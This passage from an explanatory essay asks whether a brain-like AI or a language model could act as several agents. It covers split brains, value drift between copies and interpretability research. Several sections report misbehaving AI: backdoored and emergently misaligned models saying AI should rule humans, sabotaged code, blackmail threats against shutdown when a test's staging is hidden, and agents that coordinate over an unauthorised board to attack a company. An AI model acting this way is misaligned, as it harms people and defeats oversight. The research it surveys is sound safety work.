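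Brains also do most of their communicating locally, so a 700-fold difference does not make a machine 700 times more divided than a brain. The callosum has 250 million axons and the cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so perhaps one cortical neuron in sixty sends a fibre to the other hemisphere. BT's brain seems to work as one with only a centimetre of the callosum left. Neuromorphic chips also need less capacity than conventional ones because they send messages only when neurons fire, although this saving shrinks in large, densely connected networks that fire often. To judge whether a machine's links have enough capacity, engineers would need to know how much the mind running on it has to send, and nobody knows that yet.

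### How far apart can two halves be?

Signals also take time to travel. They move through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. A signal takes 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres, a little less than the distance from London to New York.

Signals in the brain travel far more slowly than signals between computers, but over much shorter distances. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), James Ringo and colleagues estimate that an average-sized insulated fibre between the left and right temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. If an artificial brain ran at human speed, its two halves could therefore be on different continents with no more delay between them than between the two halves of a human brain.

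The picture changes if the artificial brain runs faster. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain gets through 25 seconds' worth of thinking in 25 milliseconds. Its halves would have to wait 25 subjective seconds for a message to cross the ocean, and 50 for an answer. (A subjective second here means as much processing as a human brain does in a second. It might not feel like a second, since, as Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, points out, different kinds of minds might experience time very differently.)

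| Speed compared with a human brain | One-way delay over 5,000 km, in subjective time | Distance at which the delay matches the callosum's 25 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 25 milliseconds | 5,000 km |
| 20 times | Half a second | 250 km |
| 1,000 times | 25 seconds | 5 km |
| 1,000,000 times | About 7 hours | 5 metres |

These figures are minimums, because real cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along them adds delay. New Electronics reports that Hala Point can already run all its neurons at twenty times human speed, and fewer neurons at up to 200 times human speed.

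People have delays like these in conversation. Two colleagues who exchange messages every half minute can work on a project together, but they can't jointly decide how to catch a falling glass. A fast mind with halves on two continents would have to make many of its decisions in one half before the other could contribute.

Delay does not have to divide an emulation, though. If a spike takes 25 milliseconds to cross the callosum, the program has to deliver it 25 simulated milliseconds after the neuron fired. At 1,000 times human speed, that is 25 real microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel through five kilometres of optical fibre. If the message is late, the program can make the receiving half wait. The emulated person would not notice, because her simulated time would stop as well. Some callosal fibres are much thicker and faster than average, so the real limit would be shorter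 than five kilometres.

A slow link therefore slows an emulation down but does not by itself divide it. The halves would begin to work separately only if engineers let each one continue without waiting for the other's messages, or discarded messages to save capacity. Engineers would have a reason to do this, since an emulation that waited for every message between London and New York could run no faster than a human brain.

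### Does delay make the halves specialise?

Ringo and colleagues suggested that signal delays between the hemispheres have already shaped the human brain. One crossing of the callosum may be tolerable, but a task that needs several would be too slow. They conjectured that the brain avoids this by keeping everything needed for a detailed, urgent task in one hemisphere. Since overlapping tasks share circuits, groups of skills would end up on the same side. The theory predicts that elephants and whales, with their larger brains, also have highly specialised hemispheres.

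They supported the idea with a small simulated network. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric collaboration*, found two problems with the simulation. Both simulated hemispheres fed the same output units, so they could depend on each other without using the simulated callosum. The original study also compared networks with callosal delays of one and ten time steps. When Cipollini and Cottrell shifted one set of results by nine steps, the difference between the two delays, the curves matched. The longer delay had postponed cooperation between the hemispheres but had not otherwise reduced it.

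They also cite evidence from real brains against the theory. People with a larger callosum tend to have less lopsided brains, yet the extra fibres are mostly thin and slow. Small-brained animals also have specialised hemispheres.

Cipollini and Cottrell think that unreliable timing matters more than long delays. Many callosal fibres are extremely thin at birth, so their signals arrive at erratic times, but they become more reliable as they mature. To test their idea, they trained 25 networks with perfect links between two simulated hemispheres and 25 with slightly noisy links, then cut the links. The noisy networks learned more slowly, but cutting the links harmed them less because each half had learned to do more by itself.

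If they are right, an artificial brain with slow but dependable links would be less likely to specialise than one with fast links that sometimes lose messages. Growth could matter for a similar reason. Cipollini and Cottrell describe an earlier simulation by Lewis and Elman (2008) in which delays changed as the network grew, and the faster it grew, the more the links between the hemispheres hindered learning. This suggests enlarging an artificial brain in occasional steps and giving it time to adjust after each, though networks of a few dozen units are weak evidence for engineering advice.

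Even if one half did specialise, its goals would not have to differ from the other half's. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have different skills but usually the same aim for the patient.

### Three routes to different motives

The parts of an artificial brain could acquire different motives in three ways. They differ in what engineers could do about them.

Copies of a mind can come into conflict if they get different reward signals. Suppose engineers put two copies into two robots, and each copy gets a reward when its own robot's battery is full. The code is identical, but one copy wants robot A charged and the other wants robot B charged. If there is only one charging point, they have a conflict that sharing information won't remove. The same could happen to a divided brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a view that a person's drives and temperament depend on the body's hormones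 and metabolism, so that a faithful emulation would have to simulate them. If engineers gave each half of the emulation its own simulated body, each half would have its own hunger. Linking both halves to one body would avoid this.

Parts of a system can come to disagree because they have had different experiences. In a system that buys supplies for a factory, one part might have dealt with a firm only when it delivered late, and another only when it delivered on time. They would disagree about whether to order from it. Better links between the parts would fix this if they differed only in information. But if they never compare records, each may turn its opinion into a lasting habit or preference, so that they differ in more than information.

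Two parts of an artificial brain could learn different values from the same reward, because a reward signal doesn't fully determine what a learner comes to value. Suppose both parts get rewards when a supervisor praises a tidy warehouse. One may come to care about the warehouse being tidy, and the other about being praised. They will behave alike as long as the supervisor judges correctly. If she starts praising a warehouse that only looks tidy, one part will want to clean it and the other will want to hide the mess, even though both have the same information and have always had the same reward. Trevarthen's split-brain monkeys were a mild case, since each hemisphere learned to prefer a different shape when both were rewarded with the same food pellets.

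Engineers could distinguish these routes by experiment. They could first give both parts the same information and see whether the disagreement continued. If it did, they could swap the parts' reward signals. If the parts' preferences soon switched too, that would suggest the first route, and if they stayed the same, the third. The swap would have to be brief, because a learning system would eventually adapt to its new rewards.

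A split-brain patient's hemispheres share a body, a source of drives and decades of learning, which largely protects them from the first route and partly from the third. Two copies of an artificial mind might not share a body, but they would start with the same values.

### A toy model of drift

Whether those values stay close depends on how fast they drift and how strongly something pulls them back together. The model below only illustrates this, using invented numbers.

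Take two copies of a mind and describe each one's values by a single number, such as how much it prefers speed to accuracy. The numbers start out equal. At each step, synchronisation removes a fraction *s* of the gap between them, and then each copy drifts at random with a variance of 1. Variance measures spread, and its square root gives the size of a typical change, so a typical drift is about 1 per copy per step. The rule is:

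new gap = (1 − *s*) × old gap + difference between the two drifts

The two drifts are independent, so the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 = 2. If V is the variance of the gap, each step gives:

new V = (1 − *s*)² × old V + 2

The variance stops growing when the new V equals the old one, which happens at V = 2 ÷ (1 − (1 − *s*)²). For small *s*, this is close to 1 ÷ *s*.

| Fraction of the gap removed per step | Variance after 10 steps | Variance after 100 steps | In the long run |
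|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.1 | 9 | 10.5 | Settles near 10 |
| *s* = 0.01 | 18 | 87 | Settles near 100 |
| *s* = 0 | 20 | 200 | Grows without limit |

Even weak synchronisation stops the gap between copies from growing indefinitely, but this effect takes a long time to appear. After ten steps, copies that remove 1% of the gap at each step have drifted nearly as far apart as copies that never synchronise. Engineers who tested a divided system only briefly could easily fail to notice that they had cut its last useful link.

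The model also shows why "connected" is too crude a description. Making synchronisation ten times weaker makes the typical gap about three times wider (the square root of 10 is about 3.2). How much that matters depends on how large a gap the two copies can tolerate before they start working against each other, which we can't work out from the model.

It leaves out several other things that could change the result:

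- Real drift may not be random. If the copies have different jobs, each job may push its copy's values in a constant direction. Suppose this adds *d* to the gap at each step. The average gap then settles at *d* ÷ *s*, so ten times weaker synchronisation makes the gap ten times wider, not three.
- Synchronisation keeps the copies close to each other but not to where they started. If each copy moves halfway towards the other, their average still drifts without limit. The copies may remain a single agent whose goals have become something that nobody intended.
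- Values are not one number. Averaging "likes jazz" and "likes silence" doesn't obviously give a sensible preference, and averaging the connections of two networks that have learned separately can produce one that works badly.
- The copies do nothing about their own synchronisation. A real part that had come to want something different would have a reason to avoid having its goals overwritten.

### New goals without a cut

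An artificial brain could also acquire conflicting goals as it grew, even if all its links stayed intact. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study the theory of agents, use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping a system's parts from working against each other, and they give three reasons why this is hard.

A system may have to divide a big task into smaller ones. If it is building a house, it might create a part that works on the stairs, and it needs this part to care about the stairs only as they serve that house. Giving the part the entire aim would ensure this, but the part would then be a second house-builder and the task would be no smaller. The system may instead give the part a stand-in for the real aim, such as a score, and the part may then find ways to raise the score that don't help the house.

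The third reason is that engineers usually find modern AI systems by search instead of writing them line by line. They set up a training process that tries many possible programs and keeps what works. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the problem is rich enough, this process may find a program that itself pursues a goal. Training will favour goals that help with the task, but those goals can differ from the task itself. In their example, a search for something that makes pizza could produce something that enjoys kneading dough. Its behaviour would depart from the task only when pizza no longer required kneading.

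In their account, size matters mainly when parts grow unequally. They describe an imaginary agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first part may become easier than doing well. A design that works only while its parts are evenly matched lacks what they call robustness to relative scale. Doubling every part of an artificial brain might therefore be safer than making one part ten times larger.

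They concede that treating these two parts as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. The argument shows how a conflict could arise, but not how often it would. According to AI Safety Book's *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, an appendix to a textbook, conflict between goals inside an AI system may stop it from behaving as a unified agent. Human brains are some evidence that this doesn't have to happen. They contain many specialised systems that learn from different signals, yet people still mostly act as one agent, although they sometimes give in to temptation.

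### Splitting a mind with an insulator

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Bostrom (2006) considers a division that creates no difference in motives. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences, and imagines one built from copper wire. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component, then moves the two halves apart. Each half is now a complete computer running the same program with the same inputs. Bostrom argues that there are now two streams of experience instead of one.

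He places the change at the moment the insulator goes in, not when the halves are moved apart. Before the insulator, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the block through the lower half. Afterwards it can't, so each half would respond separately if their inputs differed.

Bostrom's test for two minds is therefore what the halves would do with different inputs, even if they never get any. Experiments on split-brain patients rely on the same idea. In a footnote, he says that people consider these patients a possible case of two minds only because their hemispheres seem to have different experiences, whereas his two computers have identical ones.

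Someone could also add the insulator gradually, and Bostrom thinks the result depends on how. If they insulate one component after another, larger and larger fragments of the experience exist twice. If they instead put an imperfect insulator through the whole machine at once, so that signals cross only sometimes, all of the experience may be partly duplicated. Bostrom suggests there could then be a fractional number of minds, such as 1.78. He finds it implausible that a tiny change in the insulator could abruptly turn one mind into two, whereas Koch expects such an abrupt split when a surgeon cuts a few more axons.

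Copying an agent and having the copies diverge are separate events. Two identical computers in identical surroundings would make the same choices for the same reasons indefinitely, so they could have two streams of experience and never disagree. They would cause practical problems only when their inputs differed, and how quickly would depend on how much they learned from the differences. Engineers who wanted to prevent conflict would do better to watch for these differences than to look for the moment of the split.

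Bostrom's case assumes that the right computation is enough for experience, which many philosophers reject. His point about different inputs holds either way, because it concerns what the two machines would do.

### Can designers keep the parts together?

Some writers on emulation expect designers to prevent drift with methods that nobody can use on a brain. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that emulated people could form "superorganisms", groups of copies that act for a shared purpose. Their owners could save a copy whose loyalty they had tested and keep resetting later copies to that version before their values changed much.

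In the toy model, this pulls each copy back to a fixed point instead of towards the other copy, so it limits how far their average drifts as well as the gap between them. It would also make the copies predictable, which would matter to anyone who employed thousands of them.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines emulations that typically run about 1,000 times faster than human brains. Many would be short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, that do one task and then end or retire. A copy that lasts an afternoon has little time to develop ambitions of its own. Hanson also expects fast emulations to gather in dense cities, where short distances would reduce signal delays.

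Shulman and Hanson wrote about whole minds that exist in many copies. In a single mind with weakly linked halves, the halves may hold different skills and memories, so engineers couldn't simply overwrite one with the other. They could still connect both halves to a single reward system, add links between them, or slow the mind down until messages between the halves arrived in time. Each option has drawbacks, but none seems to require a new discovery.

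A harder problem is keeping values fixed while letting the mind learn. Returning a copy to its saved version erases what it has learned since, including useful skills. Engineers would want to keep the skills and discard the changes in values, but a brain-like system may store both in the same connections. Similarly, a nurse who has worked on a ward for ten years may have become better at the job and also changed her mind about what good care is. It would be difficult to undo the change in her views without losing some of her skill.

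## Do today's AI systems act as several agents?

Nobody has built a brain-like AI large enough to show whether it would act as several agents. The nearest thing researchers can test is the language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). With further training, it becomes an assistant that can answer questions, write code and operate other software.

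Language models are poor stand-ins for brains, and some of the differences affect how many agents there could be. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all using the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so two copies can't slowly learn different values, as the weakly linked halves of an artificial brain might. If one copy starts to behave oddly, its operators can delete it and start a new one. The copies also don't share a body, as a split-brain patient's hemispheres do.

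*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) adds that a language model has no body that produces pain or pleasure, nothing like the brainstem mechanisms that keep a brain awake, and no hemispheres. Results from these models are therefore only indirect evidence about brain-like AI. But researchers can change a single piece of information inside a model and observe the effect, which they can't do in a patient.

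### One controller for many modules

Some AI systems run several programs side by side, and their builders have met a problem that reminded them of split brains. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes characters that the company Altera placed in the computer game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make things. Each character ran ten modules at once, for jobs such as talking, remembering, setting goals and carrying out actions. The modules read from and wrote to a shared store of information.

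This let a character react quickly while it was still planning, but it could also say one thing and do another. In the report's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off to explore, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Ahn and colleagues compare this with patients whose hands fight each other after surgeons cut the corpus callosum.

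The solution was a module called the Cognitive Controller, which makes all the high-level decisions. It receives selected information from the shared store and broadcasts its decisions to the other modules. Abby should then promise a pickaxe only if she has decided to hand one over.

Abby's modules are more like P.S.'s hemispheres when his left hand chose the shovel than like two rivals. Her talking module had no information about what her action module had chosen, and neither module had the goal of keeping the pickaxe. A controller is a sensible fix for that lack of information. It might work less well on a module with a goal of its own, such as a talking module that had learned to please whoever was speaking.

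The experiments don't show how much the controller helped, because every version they compared kept it, even the one with only three modules. Characters with all ten modules collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, and they did better than characters without the module that compares an action's expected result with its actual result. In another test, characters voted on tax rates while three campaigners argued for or against taxes. Characters with all the modules later paid more or less tax depending on which side had campaigned, while those with most of the modules removed paid more in both cases. A better test would remove only the controller and count how often a character's words and actions conflicted.

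Designers have since disagreed about how far to divide the work. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described a lead agent that plans a search, sends out helpers to work in parallel and combines what they find. (Engineers use "agent" loosely for any model that acts by using software tools.) The same month, Walden Yan of the software company Cognition argued against such designs in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). In his example, two helpers split the work of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Each has made assumptions that the other can't see. Both companies still left the final decision to one agent, as Altera did.

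### Does one network share its information?

A single language model has no separate modules when training begins, but training could produce parts that don't share information with each other. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs that the parts of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 do share information.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activity, to the next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the patterns of activity that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity would alter the activity of the final layer, which determines the next token. They averaged this over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each text:

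J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

They could use J to work out, for each token, which pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. J is averaged over texts because a pattern may lead to a word in one text by accident. They call these patterns the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity.

They then edited the patterns to see what depended on them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The prompt doesn't contain the word "spider", but the pattern for "spider" appears partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

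In another test, they asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If it had kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed one answer at most.

A complete callosotomy disrupts this sort of sharing. But the four questions were run separately, so the experiment shows that many processes can use the same record, not that they all use it at the same moment.

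The rest of the network can do a lot without the J-space. When the researchers removed its most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. They also gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, it said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

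Here what the model says conflicts with what it does, as when volunteers press the correct key and then apologise for a mistake. In both cases a practised skill carries on while a separate process produces the report. Nothing suggests that the part writing Spanish has a different aim.

In a commentary Anthropic invited from outside researchers, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some of the model's representations are widely available but question whether these form one stream. Perhaps some are available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two sets hardly affect each other. In that case, the model would be less unified than the word "workspace" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues agree that their method captures the workspace only approximately, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

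Dehaene and Naccache suggest an experiment similar to split-brain surgery, to see whether a "suitably partitioned model" could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree. Engineers could train a model in two halves with few connections between them, give each half different information, and look for conflicting contents. They could then give both halves the same facts and check whether any disagreement remained.

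### One model, several characters

A model trained only to predict text has to be able to imitate anyone who wrote some of it. The later training that turns it into an assistant gives it a more stable character. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after this later training, using a message in which a user mentions taking a dose of medicine without realising it is dangerous. In the trained assistant, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the J-space, the model's workspace, while it was still reading the message. In the earlier model, these words appeared only once it began its reply, and what appeared before then seemed to concern the user. The model therefore already had a workspace before the later training gave it the assistant's point of view.

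A model's character can also change through training that seems to have little to do with it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The change did not appear in a model trained on the same code when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a security class. So the code alone was not responsible, and the first model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write such code.

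In one variation, the flawed code appeared in training only after a trigger phrase, and the trained model gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present. This resembles a patient who switches identity when someone uses a particular name, but here the experimenters have the advantage of knowing what caused the switch.

Later in 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared a model's activity before and after such training, using a tool that breaks that activity down into many simpler patterns. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the altered model behave better. Training the altered model on a few hundred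 examples of good behaviour also undid most of the change.

Gurnee and colleagues found a hidden character by a different method. They examined a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. According to Anthropic, the model's J-space contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, even when the code that followed looked unremarkable. An unaltered model's J-space contained no such words.

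These results show that a model's aims can change and that a character can have an identifiable basis inside the network. To show that one network contains two agents, researchers would need to find two sets of aims that both influence what the model does, each pursued in ways that avoid interference from the other. The sabotaging model seems to have one set of bad aims in place of its earlier, better ones. The model with the trigger phrase has two ways of behaving, but it alternates between them.

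Role-play gives a reason to think that one system often manages several roles. When Claude plays a character other than itself, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in its J-space at the start of each turn, as one would expect from an actor aware of being on stage. A second agent would not need to label its own words as fiction. However, these labels show only that the network represents the role as a role, and the role could still influence its actions while it lasts.

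There are also signs of internal conflict. Researchers can write the beginning of a model's reply themselves so that it picks an option the model normally rejects. When they did this with Claude, the word "BUT" appeared in its J-space, yet Claude went on to defend the choice. This resembles Sperry's patients shaking their heads at their own wrong answers. But Claude has no known division, and a single agent can also go along with something it dislikes.

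A system may also behave differently only because it has different information. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with a staged story in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests, but one agent is enough to explain it, since the model no longer represented the story as staged.

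### A network as a pool of subagents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory of how several agents could make up one network. It defines an agent as a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, such as the next token. The idea is that an agent expects the outcomes it tries to bring about, so its probabilities also reflect, in a sense, what it favours.

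Suppose two subagents influence how a model replies. Both usually favour a plain answer, but one (the joker) sometimes wants a joke and the other (the lecturer) sometimes wants a lecture. Lee and colleagues combine their probabilities with a logarithmic pool:

P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂ ÷ Z

The weights β₁ and β₂ set each subagent's influence and add up to 1. Z scales the results to add up to 100%. With equal weights, the pool takes the square root of the product of the two subagents' probabilities. The joker assigns a joke a probability of 9% and the lecturer assigns it 1%, so a joke gets √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03. A lecture also gets 0.03 and a plain answer gets 0.90. These add up to 0.96, and dividing each by 0.96 gives the pooled probabilities in the table.

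A subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome that occurs. Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. It rises when the outcomes the subagent expects happen more often.

| Who decides | Plain answer | Joke | Lecture | Joker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joker alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Lecturer alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.533 |
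| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |
| Plain average of the two | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |

The joker does better in the pool than alone, and by symmetry so does the lecturer. Each gets fewer of its own eccentric answers, but more plain answers and only a few more of the ones it least expects. Lee and colleagues call this strict unanimity because every member gains. They prove that plain averaging, which leaves both worse off here, can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

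The format of the output also matters, because the subagents cannot all gain when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are a joke and a plain answer, and two subagents give a joke different probabilities. The pool's probability lies between theirs. A subagent gains only if the pool gives the outcome it thinks more likely a higher probability than it does itself. The pool gives a joke a higher probability than the subagent less inclined to joke does, so that subagent gains only if it already thinks a joke more likely than not. The other subagent must then think so too, but the pool gives a joke a lower probability than it does, so it does not gain.

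With three or more outcomes, all the subagents in a group can gain, but some sets of subagents are incompatible whatever their weights. A subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a job may benefit an employee but not the part of her that wants more sleep.

The theory fits neural networks well. A language model's last step turns each token's score into a probability, and adding two sets of scores before this step has the same effect as a logarithmic pool. So if several parts of the network contribute to the scores, one can treat each part as a subagent.

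However, Lee and colleagues prove that any set of probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents, two or more. A model that gives a plain answer 93.75% of the time could contain my joker and lecturer, or fifty subagents with other tastes, and behave the same either way. We therefore can't use the theory to count the agents in a network from its output alone.

Its definition of an agent is also very broad. Under this definition, a weather forecast that gives rain a 90% probability would count as favouring rain, although a forecast has no desires. An agent in the ordinary sense has to act on its preferences.

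Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. People have reported that after a model learns to be helpful, it can become easier to make it act in the opposite way. Suppose training gives more weight to a friendly component, Luigi, while the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was. In the theory, either a hostile component, Waluigi, must gain weight to offset the change, or other friendly components must lose it.

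The paper concludes that Waluigi must grow if no friendly component loses weight and only one component is hostile. But the weights always add up to one, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, some other component has to lose. The paper counts every component that isn't hostile as friendly, so that condition can never hold. In this theory, Waluigi may grow but doesn't have to.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a small change of a given size, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They call their analysis a theoretical baseline, not an "immediate mechanistic identification claim about any particular model". "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for directions in the mathematics, and the theorems hold whether or not anyone can find those directions in a real network. The "toxic persona" pattern may be a real example of such a direction,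 but the theory neither predicted it nor depends on it.

### Many copies with one plan

Separate AI agents can also act together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found that the agents had coordinated for several days through a message board that nobody had authorised. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

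OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult security test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy in which some assigned jobs to others. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

These agents shared information by writing to one another, as separate people do. By Schechter's distinction between direct and indirect interaction, they were many cooperating agents. Having the same developer, and probably much the same training, may have helped them agree on a plan, but they still needed the message board to share what each had learned.

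It is harder to classify what happened when the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget. It handed its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources, which took charge. There were two agents if we count running copies, but the second took over the first one's information and aim, and this definition of an agent depends on those.
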